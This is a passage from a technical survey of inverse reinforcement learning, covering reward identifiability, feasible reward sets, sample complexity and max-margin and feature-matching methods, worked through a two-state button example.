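Pooling recordings from different experts can make them look like one expert with a preference that none of them has. Suppose one expert prefers A and always presses "left", while another prefers B and always presses "right". Each provides one three-step trajectory from each starting state, so the first expert's recordings are A-A-A and B-A-A, and the second's are A-B-B and B-B-B. Five of the six presses in A are "left", and five of the six in B are "right". The pooled record looks like a single expert who prefers to stay put, and no reward that depends only on the state gives "left" the advantage in A and "right" the advantage in B. Pooling feature averages instead hides both preferences, because over infinite runs the average for "in B" is (0.5 + 9.5)/2 = 5, the same as for an expert who presses at random.

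If each trajectory has one goal throughout, the learner can group the trajectories and infer a reward for each group. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) also allows the goal to change partway through a trajectory. It assumes that the expert has K possible rewards and switches between them with fixed probabilities. The method uses EM to estimate which reward was active at each step, and then infers each reward from the steps that probably belong to it. The researcher has to choose K, whereas some earlier methods infer the number of goals from the data. According to Zhu and colleagues, however, those methods often create redundant goals and switch rapidly between them.

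They compared their method with one in which the reward drifts smoothly over time, on a simulated grid and on recordings of mice in a 127-node maze. Their method predicted behaviour better in both, and they conclude that sudden switches describe the changes in goals better than gradual drift. The grid is weak evidence for this because its simulated expert was built to switch suddenly. On the grid, their method also predicted better when both methods had only one goal, so part of its advantage there comes from how it infers each reward, not from how it models switching.

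### States the expert never visits

The frequency formulas fail in an unvisited state because they divide zero by zero. For such states, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that all actions, or all successors, are equally likely. Under this assumption, "left" in the running example would lead to A and B equally often, although it actually always leads to A.

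Features can let the learner infer rewards for states the expert never visited. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid with one feature for each 16 by 16 block of cells. The learner applies what it infers about a block's reward to all 256 cells in the block, including any the expert never entered. This only helps if cells in the same block have the same reward.

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) consider a learner that has only logged data and must find the feasible reward set, which is the set of rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. Their definition requires the expert to act optimally only in states it can reach. Where the log doesn't show what an action does, they consider every possibility. They define one set of rewards that make the expert optimal under every possibility, and another set of rewards that do so under at least one. The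 true feasible set contains the first set and is contained in the second, and no method can narrow this range without more data or assumptions.

Suppose the learner has watched an expert that always presses "right" and has never seen "left" pressed. A reward of 1 for being in B certainly makes the expert optimal, since "right" leads to B and no state is better. A second reward adds a bonus of 0.5 for pressing "left" in A. With the true transitions, "left" in A is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6 and "right" is worth 9, so the expert is still optimal. If "left" led to B, it would be worth 9.5 and the expert would be making a mistake. The learner doesn't know where "left" leads, so it can't tell whether the second reward is feasible.

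Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the data come only from a deterministic expert, the learner can be certain only of reward functions that give the expert's action at least as much reward as any other action in the same state. This excludes every case in which the expert gives up an immediate reward for a later one, and they remark that it brings IRL closer to behavioural cloning. Trajectories from someone who tries other actions, expert or not, can remove the restriction.

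### How much data the feasible set requires

In the two papers by Metelli and colleagues, the learner has a simulator where it can try any action in any state, and it can ask what the expert would do in any state. Lazzati and colleagues instead use two logs, one of the expert and one of a second policy that explores more widely. In the table, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the permitted error, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The formulas omit constants and some logarithmic factors.

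| Result | Data | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Simulator queries | γ²SA / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²) |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Simulator queries | H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε² |
| Lazzati and colleagues, expert's log | Trajectories | log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ρ_E)) |
| Lazzati and colleagues, second log | Trajectories | H³Z log(1/δ)(log(1/δ) + S′) / ε² + log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ρ_b)) |

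The 2021 result concerns a reward that the learner will use in a second environment with discount factor γ′, and it measures error by the action values there. It assumes that every reward feasible in the first environment is also feasible in the second. The rewired buttons described earlier violate this assumption, since a reward for pressing "right" fits only the original wiring. The same paper tests an algorithm that chooses which state-action pairs to sample. On a problem with six states and ten actions, the algorithm found a nearly optimal policy with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed to do better when samples were few.

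The 2023 result is stricter because it requires, simultaneously, that every feasible reward have an estimated counterpart within ε and that every estimated reward have a feasible one within ε. The learner needs only the average value of the next state to evaluate one fixed reward, but it needs the whole distribution over next states to cover all rewards at once, which accounts for the second factor of S. Metelli and colleagues also prove that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the hardest problems require at least 6.8 million queries on average at a confidence of 97 per cent. If the transitions are the same at every step, the figure falls to about 680,000.

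These guarantees require that small errors in T cause only small changes in the feasible set. The 2023 paper shows that this can fail when the reward can depend only on the state. Suppose "right" leads to B with probability 0.501 and "left" does so with probability 0.5. An expert who presses "right" must value B at least as much as A. If the learner estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501, it infers the opposite preference. With action-dependent rewards, the estimate of the feasible set is stable because a tiny bonus for pressing "right" can offset the difference in probabilities.

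For logged data, the number of expert trajectories needed depends on ρ_E, the probability of the rarest situation the expert can reach, and not on ε. This is because the expert is deterministic, so the learner needs only one example of each situation. If the rarest situation occurs in 1 per cent of trajectories, the learner needs 299 trajectories for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The second log must also be large enough to estimate the transitions. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the second policy reaches, S′ is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step, and ρ_b is the probability of its rarest combination. Nobody has shown whether these amounts of data are the smallest possible.

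*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) earlier gave nearly optimal guarantees for logged data. Lazzati and colleagues object that these guarantees hold only if the log covers everything reachable or comes from a policy close to the expert's.

All of these bounds apply to problems small enough to list every state. Reinforcement learning handles larger ones by assuming structure, such as transitions that are linear in known features. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves that this structure isn't enough to estimate the feasible set efficiently. Even if the learner can query a deterministic expert in any state, the number of queries it needs grows with the number of states. Efficient algorithms exist when the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the difficulty is in learning it. *Reward Compatibility*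 (2025) extends the negative result to suboptimal experts and proposes grading rewards by how badly they fit instead of sorting them into feasible and infeasible.

Other recent work uses demonstrations from more than one environment, so that the reward carries over to new ones. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a guarantee for finite demonstrations from several experts who share a reward but face sufficiently different transitions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where to collect the next demonstration. The learner first cycles through the available environments for a reliable estimate, then picks whichever should reduce its uncertainty about the reward. The rate in the paper's guarantee doesn't depend on the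 number of available environments, and this approach needed significantly fewer demonstrations in the experiments.

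## Which rewards are consistent with the expert's behaviour

More demonstrations reduce sampling error, but even exact knowledge of the expert's policy π_E wouldn't identify a single reward. From here on, we assume that the learner has the exact π_E, as well as M\R. The feasible reward set contains every reward for which the behaviour model predicts π_E. Its size depends on the behaviour model, the form of the reward, and how many environments the learner has observed the expert in.

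### The Ng–Russell condition

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by characterising this set for an optimal expert. Take a deterministic expert and a reward that depends only on the state, and relabel the actions so that the expert's action in every state has the name a₁. Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities T(·|s,a), and write R and V as columns with one number per state. The expert's values satisfy V = R + γP_{a₁}V, so

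V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1.

A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its own action has the highest Q-value under that policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University, spells out what this requires. The immediate reward R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison, and only the expected value of the next state matters: P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives the Ng–Russell condition,

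(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

In the running example, a₁ is "right". The inverse matrix has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10), so V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B) and V(B) = 10R(B). Both rows of P_right − P_left are (−1, 1), and multiplying this matrix by the inverse leaves it unchanged. The condition therefore reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). The true reward of (0, 1) satisfies it, but so do (0, 0.001), (−50, −7) and any pair of equal numbers, including zero in both states.

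*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, instead compares the expert's values with those of every other policy. The zero reward is again an obvious solution. The two formulations describe the same set of rewards, but the Ng–Russell condition is much shorter. With 100 states and 4 actions, it has 300 inequalities, while there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies to compare.

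Requiring the expert's action to be strictly best excludes the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. This is because the feasible rewards form a cone, meaning that multiplying a feasible reward by any positive number gives another feasible reward.

### Values and gaps

When the reward can also depend on the action, the feasible set has a simple form. A reward makes the expert optimal in every state if and only if we can write it as

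R(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′) − g(s,a),

where V(s) can be any number, the gap g(s,a) is never negative, and the gap of the expert's own action is zero. To see that every feasible reward has this form, let V be the optimal value function and let g(s,a) be V(s) − Q\*(s,a), the loss from taking action a once. Conversely, if a reward has this form, then R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′) equals V(s) for the expert's action and is no larger for any other. So V solves the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution, and the expert's actions attain the maximum.

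In the example, the true reward has V = (9, 10) and a gap of 0.9 for "left" in both states. A reward of 1 for pressing "right" has V = (10, 10) and gaps of 1. Any choice of two values and two non-negative gaps gives a reward consistent with "always right".

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, gives the condition for an expert that uses all of its optimal actions. Any action the expert never takes must be worse than the ones it does take, so that action's gap must be strictly positive.

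The form also helps to check claims about the set. To show how little an optimal policy reveals, Cao and colleagues say that one could give the expert's action any positive reward in each state and every other action zero. This works if the positive reward is the same in every state, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose pressing "right" earns a reward of 100 in A and 1 in B. Then V is (109, 10) for "always right", and the gap for "left" in B would have to be −88.1, because the expert would do better to press "left" in B, go back to A and collect another 100.

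### The feasible set as a normal cone

A policy's score is the sum of its occupancy measure times the reward, so the expert gets the highest score when

Σ_{s,a} (d^{π_E}(s,a) − d(s,a)) R(s,a) ≥ 0 for every occupancy measure d.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses the same expression for how much an agent loses by not acting as the human would. Because the balance conditions are linear, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a region with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The rewards that satisfy the inequality are the directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than d^{π_E}. These rewards form the normal cone of the polytope at d^{π_E}.

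In the running example, the polytope is a four-sided figure in a plane, although each of its points has four coordinates. Substituting the form with values and gaps makes the inequality easy to read, because the balance conditions cancel the values:

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_{s,a} d^π(s,a) g(s,a)

A policy that presses "left" only in B has a discounted count of 5 for that action, so it loses 5g(B,left). A policy that presses "left" only in A loses 5g(A,left). These two policies are the neighbouring corners, and comparing the expert with both shows that neither gap can be negative. The two free values correspond to the two directions at right angles to the plane. Changing the reward along either direction changes every policy's score by the same amount.

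Each of the four deterministic policies has its own normal cone. The four cones fill the space of rewards and overlap only at their edges. A learner that knows an optimal expert's policy can tell which cone the reward is in, but not where in the cone it is.

The normal cone equals the set defined by values and gaps only if the expert visits every state. If the expert always started in B and pressed "right", it would never reach A, so its score would be the highest possible even under a reward that made its planned action in A a mistake.

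### What a soft-optimal expert reveals

A soft-optimal expert reveals how large the gaps are, because it makes costly mistakes less often. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes the rewards that remain. Let π_E give every action a positive probability, and assume that the learner knows λ and γ. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

R(s,a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

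has π_E as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function. No other rewards have π_E as their soft-optimal policy.

For the proof, move the last term to the left, which gives R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) v(s′) = λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s). Put this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation:

λ log Σ_a exp((λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π_E(a|s) = v(s)

So v solves the soft Bellman equation, and since that equation has only one solution, v is the soft value function. The action values are λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s), and their softmax is π_E. Conversely, any reward with soft-optimal policy π_E satisfies λ log π_E(a|s) = Q_λ(s,a) − V_λ(s). Writing out Q_λ and rearranging gives the formula with v = V_λ. Cao and colleagues prove uniqueness differently, by applying Jensen's inequality to the states where two candidate value functions differ most and least.

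This form replaces the unknown gap in the optimal expert's form with the known quantity −λ log π_E(a|s), but the values v(s) are still unconstrained. The reward has |S| × |A| entries, while the policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one v(s) per state. Raising every v(s) by c is harmless, since it only adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. Other changes to the values are potential shaping.

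In the example, the reward has four entries and the policy supplies only two numbers, so two remain free. Setting v = 0 gives a reward of −0.341 for "right" and −1.241 for "left" in both states. Under this reward, the expert prefers pressing "right" to pressing "left" but has no preference between A and B.

### Swapping the buttons

The choice of v does not affect the learner's predictions while the buttons keep their original wiring. If someone swaps the wiring, as in the earlier comparison with behavioural cloning, the true expert presses "left", which now leads to B, 71.1 per cent of the time. A learner using the reward with v = 0 still predicts that the expert will press "right", which now leads to A, more often than "left".

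The other feasible rewards lead to different predictions. Let δ = v(B) − v(A). Under the reward that v defines, the immediate reward is 0.9δ − 0.9 higher for "left" than for "right". After the swap, "left" also leads to B, which is worth δ more than A, and this adds another 0.9δ to the difference. The log-odds of pressing "left" are therefore 1.8δ − 0.9. The table shows four rewards that all give "right" a probability of 0.711 under the original wiring. The last column shows the true reward that a soft-optimal agent with the inferred reward would receive after the swap.

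| v(A), v(B) | Reward in A for "left", "right" | Reward in B for "left", "right" | Probability of "left" after the swap | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.241, −0.341 | −1.241, −0.341 | 0.289 | 3.10 |
| 0, 1 | −1.241, −1.241 | −0.241, −0.241 | 0.711 | 6.90 |
| 12.41, 13.41 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.711 | 6.90 |
| 1, 0 | −1.141, 0.659 | −2.141, −0.341 | 0.063 | 1.07 |

Pressing at random would earn 5, so a learner that settles on v = 0 earns less than one that learned nothing. The second and third rows differ only by a constant, 1.241. Since δ can be any number, the demonstrations are compatible with every probability of "left" strictly between 0 and 1 after the swap. Unlimited data from the original wiring would not narrow that range.

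### A second environment

The demonstrations leave v free because they mix the immediate reward of an action with the value of where it leads. A second environment can separate the two. Suppose the learner sees a soft-optimal expert with the same reward R(s,a) in two environments, with transitions T and T̃ and discount factors γ and γ̃. Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if the equations

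w(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_{s′} T̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

hold only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. Their Theorem 2 states that in this case the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, if any reward fits both.

To prove the theorem, suppose two rewards R and R′ both explain both policies. By Theorem 1, each reward has a value function in each environment. Let w be the difference between the two value functions in the first environment and w̃ the difference in the second. Subtracting R′ from R cancels the log-probabilities, so R − R′ equals both sides of the equations above. The pair is value-distinguishing, so w or w̃ is a constant c. Then R − R′ is (1 − γ)c or (1 − γ̃)c in every entry, as the theorem claims.

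For the original and swapped buttons, the four equations are

(A,left): w(A) − 0.9w(A) = w̃(A) − 0.9w̃(B)

(A,right): w(A) − 0.9w(B) = w̃(A) − 0.9w̃(A)

(B,left): w(B) − 0.9w(A) = w̃(B) − 0.9w̃(B)

(B,right): w(B) − 0.9w(B) = w̃(B) − 0.9w̃(A).

Let x = w(B) − w(A) and y = w̃(B) − w̃(A). Subtracting the first equation from the second gives −x = y, and subtracting it from the third gives x = y. So x = y = 0, which means w and w̃ are constant and the condition holds. In the numerical example, the expert presses "left" with probability 0.711 after the swap, so 1.8δ − 0.9 = 0.9. This gives δ = 1, which leaves only the true reward plus a constant.

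The second environment can distinguish the two rewards without reversing the wiring. If both buttons lead to A, an expert with the true reward presses "right" with probability 0.5, while one with the v = 0 reward still does so with probability 0.711. Changing the discount factor also distinguishes them in this example. With γ̃ = 0.5 and the original wiring, the expert with the true reward presses "right" with probability 0.622, and the one with the v = 0 reward again with probability 0.711.

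If the second environment differs too little from the first, small errors in the log-odds cause large errors in the estimated reward, even though the reward is determined in theory. If "right" leads to B 99 per cent of the time in the second environment and "left" does so 1 per cent of the time, the log-odds of "right" differ between the two environments by only 0.018δ. An error of 0.01 in that difference then puts δ off by 0.56. With the buttons swapped, the same error puts δ off by less than 0.006. Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the singular values of the system of equations, leaving out the smallest because constants always solve the system.

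The set of consistent rewards also depends on which environment the learner sees. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which studies how a teacher should choose feedback for a learner, gives an example with two grid worlds that share the same reward features but have different layouts. Teaching in one yields a reward that works in both, but even unlimited teaching in the other leaves a larger set of rewards, some of which fail in the first.

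Theorem 2 also depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is R(s,a,s′), behaviour in one environment gives no information about transitions that can't happen there. None of the four transitions possible with the original buttons is possible with the swapped ones, so the two sets of demonstrations concern different entries of the reward, and nothing connects those entries. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves more generally that, wherever the transitions differ between training and deployment, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any expected value in deployment, even if the learner knows the expert's Q-function.

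### Restricting the reward instead

Without a second environment, the learner can assume more about the reward. Cao and colleagues work out when a reward that depends only on the state fits a soft-optimal expert. In the example, such a reward requires the log-odds of "right" to equal 0.9(v(B) − v(A)) in both states. They are 0.9 in both, so δ = 1, and a single environment determines the reward up to a constant. If the expert pressed "right" with probability 0.711 in A but 0.6 in B, no state-only reward would fit, so demonstrations can refute the assumption but not confirm it.

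Even a state-only reward is sometimes ambiguous. If a worker's shifts alternate between day and night regardless of the worker's actions, and the discount factor is 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 1 from every night-time state changes no decision, because the next night's discounted loss cancels each day's gain. Cao and colleagues rule this out by requiring that all states be linked. Two states are linked if some third state, or one of the two, has actions that can lead to each of them. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. With deterministic transitions, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Fu and colleagues, who proposed AIRL, published a similar condition in 2018, but Cao and colleagues object that it doesn't specify precisely what the choice of actions has to achieve. If each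 state has only one action, watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward, even if random transitions link all the states.

A deadline can replace a second environment if the reward function stays the same at every step and the learner knows what the expert gets at the end. Suppose the soft-optimal expert in the example has two presses left and gets nothing afterwards. On the last press, only the immediate reward counts, so pressing each button half the time shows that both buttons give the same reward. On the press before, the expert chooses "right" with probability 0.711, which shows that B is worth 1 more than A. For deterministic environments where the expert can stay in its starting state, Cao and colleagues prove that a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough, where d is the number of steps to the most distant state. In the example, d is 1, so two steps are enough.

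If the reward can change over time, there are |S| free numbers for every step, and the deadline no longer helps identify the reward. The learner can always set v = 0 and attribute the change from 0.711 to 0.5 to a change in the reward. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) therefore look for the feasible reward that changes as few times as possible. In this case, that reward is the true one plus a constant, and it never changes.

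Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch that one unchanging reward can explain, starts a new stretch before it, and repeats. Testing a stretch is easy because the feasible rewards at each stage are the solutions of a linear system. They prove that the result has the fewest possible reward changes. The proof relies on the fact that the values after a stretch don't affect whether one reward can explain it. They argue for this by adjusting only the last reward in the stretch, which would itself introduce a change. The claim still holds, because potential shaping with the difference in the later values adjusts the reward equally at every step.

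The same paper considers rewards built from a small number of unknown features. Finding the smallest number means minimising the rank of a matrix of rewards, which is hard in general, so the paper replaces rank with a convex approximation. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar low-rank assumption to many agents with different rewards in one environment. Each agent needs to visit only some of the states, provided that others visit the rest. If the agents' rewards don't share a few underlying features, the method fills in an agent's missing preferences from agents unlike it.

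### Other kinds of data

Demonstrations are one source of information about a reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* compares several sources by identifying which changes to the reward would leave unlimited data from each unchanged. The table applies the paper's theorems to the running example, with rewards of the form R(s,a) and known λ. A fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory, including an empty one. In a noisy comparison, a person chooses between two items with softmax probabilities based on their returns.

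| Data | What remains undetermined in the example |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert that uses all its optimal actions | Two values and the sizes of two positive gaps |
| Policy of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational expert | Two values |
| Choices between lotteries over full trajectories | A constant and a positive scale |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | A constant |
| Exact returns of full trajectories | Nothing |
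| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | At least a positive scale |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than noise-free ones, just as a soft-optimal expert reveals more than an optimal one, because the choice probabilities depend on the sizes of the rewards. A noisy judge choosing between one step in B and an empty fragment picks B with probability 0.731 if the reward in B is 1, and almost always if it is 100. A noise-free judge picks B every time in both cases. A learner needs the sizes to plan under uncertainty. For example, whether to take a certain reward of 2 or a coin toss between x and 0 depends on whether x exceeds 4, which a learner can't tell if it knows only that x is better than 2 and 2 is better than 0.

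Noise has this advantage only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly and each comparison is repeated often enough to measure its probability. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise would not reveal sizes in this way.

Ambiguity matters only if it affects what the learner does with the reward. Almost every data source they study is good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. The main exception is noise-free comparisons. Combining two sources helps when each rules out rewards that the other allows. But most of the sources are ambiguous in similar ways within one environment, so they too recommend collecting data from several environments.

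### Choosing the tasks

Amin and colleagues show that observing an expert on several tasks can help identify its reward, even when the expert is optimal and its choices therefore don't indicate how much better one action is than another. In their set-up, a person has an unknown state-only reward that stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward. For a driver, the unknown part might be courtesy to other road users and the known part a successful parallel park. Two unknown rewards lead to the same behaviour in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. The scale is no longer ambiguous because the known rewards provide a unit of measurement.

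If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the reward by binary search. Suppose the reward in A is fixed at zero, and the learner knows only that the reward in B, R(B), is between −1 and 1. In B, one button keeps the expert there and the other moves it to A, where it then remains. If the expert stays in B with no added reward, R(B) is at least 0. If it still stays when −0.5 is added to the reward in B, R(B) is at least 0.5. Each demonstration halves the interval, so seven are enough to get within 0.01. With more states, the learner can search for every state's reward using the same demonstrations, so the number needed doesn't grow.

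When the learner can't choose its tasks, an adversary could set the same one every time, and the reward would never become clear. But the learner could copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, which are tasks where the learner's policy scores more than ε below the person's. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. After each mistake, the person's demonstration rules out the candidates under which the learner's policy would have scored higher. This cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, and the algorithm fits a smaller one around what is left. With d unknown numbers, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, or about 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than a number proportional to d log(1/ε), so it is open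 whether the additional factor of d is necessary.

In Villin and colleagues' method, the learner first observes a soft-optimal expert in every available environment, then chooses where to observe next by how informative each environment is. They measure this by how much a small change in the reward would change the expert's policy there. Changes along an environment's shaping directions don't affect the policy in that environment, so no amount of data from it reveals them. The guaranteed bound on the loss in the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. In a new environment, parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals can cause additional loss, which more demonstrations from the available environments don't reduce.

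In one experiment, each problem had 20 states, 5 actions and 10 environments to choose from. The learner saw 100 demonstrations, one at a time, and Villin and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly different" sets, a reward learned in any one environment transferred poorly to all the others. In the "unevenly different" sets, some pairs of environments were much closer than others.

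| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after the initial round | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active choice helps most when some environments are near-duplicates and others are not, because visiting each in turn wastes demonstrations on the near-duplicates. The initial round, which the proof requires, made results slightly worse. IRL from a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, as it does in the button example when the learner picks the wrong v. The usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore depends on the learner having seen enough environments to identify the reward.

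In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose its mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that visited the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no reachable square is better than another, much as the expert's behaviour with the disconnected buttons shows that neither button has a reward of its own. In all of these experiments, the problems were small enough to solve exactly and the learner knew the expert's temperature.

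## What it means for a reward to explain behaviour best

The goal of IRL is to find the reward that "best explains" the expert's behaviour, but each major method defines "best" differently. Rawat and Rust describe inference as a search for the reward whose predicted behaviour best fits the observed behaviour by some measure, such as likelihood. If the expert is optimal, fit alone cannot distinguish between the feasible rewards, because they all predict the behaviour perfectly. A method must therefore add a criterion for choosing among rewards, model the expert differently, or do without a reward altogether.

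In the running example, rewards depend only on the state unless stated otherwise, and (x, y) again means a reward of x in A and y in B.

### The widest margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* prefers the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. The learner knows M\R and the whole policy, and assumes that the expert is deterministic and optimal. With a₁ again standing for the expert's action in each state, the learner solves

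maximise Σ_s min_{a≠a₁} [(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R](s) − κ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the Ng–Russell condition and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every s.

The expression in square brackets is how much more the next state is worth, on average, after the expert's action than after action a. The minimum selects the strongest alternative action in each state. Without the bound R_max, doubling the reward would double the margin, so there would be no maximum. The penalty κ, a symbol taken from *Inverse Optimization* (2021), discourages large rewards, and The Gradient explains that this form of penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states.

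Neither the minimum nor the absolute value is linear, but a linear programme can express both by using extra variables. In each state, one new variable replaces the minimum and may not exceed any of the differences, while another replaces |R(s)| and may not fall below R(s) or −R(s). Maximising the objective makes each new variable equal the quantity it replaces. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, sums the differences over all the other actions instead of taking the smallest, which gives the same result when there is only one other action.

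For an expert who always presses "right", the difference is R(B) − R(A) in both states, so the objective is

2(R(B) − R(A)) − κ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

Let R_max be 1. Each unit added to R(B) or taken from R(A) adds 2 to the objective and subtracts κ through the penalty, so the programme returns (−1, 1) if κ is below 2 and (0, 0) if it is above. Vaidyanath, in a review of the paper also titled *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports that such a threshold exists in general and concludes that the best penalty is just below it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to set the penalty to get the reward with the fewest non-zero entries, other than the all-zero reward. In this example, no penalty makes the sparse reward (0, 1) the only solution. It is a solution only at κ = 2, where it ties with many others, including (0, 0).

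*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, by Shaz-5, describes and re-implements the three problems on which Ng and Russell tested their algorithms. In the first, an agent travels from the lower left corner of a 5 by 5 grid to the upper right, and each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. In the second, a car has to reach the top of a hill and receives a reward of -1 per step until it does. The learner's reward for the car is a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of its position. The third is a continuous version of the grid, where each action moves the agent 0.2 with some noise and the true reward is 1 in a corner square and 0 elsewhere.

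Shaz-5 reports that the re-implementation came close to the true reward on the small grid, captured the structure of the car's reward, and found reasonable solutions on the continuous grid. The Gradient reproduces a figure from the original paper showing that larger penalties lead to simpler estimated rewards. These results are mostly qualitative, and the penalty favours simple rewards, such as one confined to a corner of a grid.

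Continuous problems have infinitely many optimality conditions, so the learner checks only a sample of states. A reward that is a weighted sum of features may not be able to make the expert optimal, so the learner allows violations of the conditions but counts them double. When the expert is known only from trajectories, the learner keeps a list of policies, starting with a random one. It finds the weights under which the expert outscores the listed policies by the most, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Parr calls this method inefficient but an important first step.

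The main objection to the maximum-margin criterion is that nothing about the expert suggests its reward has wide margins. An expert who prefers B by 0.01 behaves just like one who prefers it by 2, and the programme always selects the stronger preference. In the criterion's defence, an optimal expert's behaviour contains no information about the size of its preferences, so the size has to be set by something outside the data. Ng and Russell present their criteria as heuristics. A wide margin is also useful in practice, because small errors in the learner's value estimates then don't change the policy it derives.

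A softer version of the programme is less sensitive to the assumption that the expert is optimal. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the expert's action should beat each alternative by 1, and a slack variable ξ(s,a) measures any shortfall. The usual form of such a programme minimises half the sum of the squared weights plus C times the total slack. In the example, it returns (−0.56, 0.56) if C is at least 0.31, which makes the gap between the buttons exactly 1. For smaller C, the reward shrinks in proportion to C rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The required margin of 1 now sets the scale of the reward, and it is as arbitrary as R_max.

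### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng keep the loop over a growing list of policies but change its purpose. They look for a policy that scores as well as the expert, whether or not they find the reward. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features whose weights w\* have absolute values adding up to at most 1. The expert doesn't have to be optimal. Write μ(π) for the list of a policy's feature expectations. If a policy's list is within ε of the expert's, then

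|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w\*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every permitted w\*, so the learner can match the expert's score without knowing the true weights.

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and put it on the list.
2. Find the weights w, with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list and return to step 2.

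Step 2 is the same calculation a support vector machine performs to separate two groups of points, here the expert and the listed policies. A simpler version, the projection method, tracks one reachable point and uses the direction from that point to the expert's features as w, so it needs no special solver.

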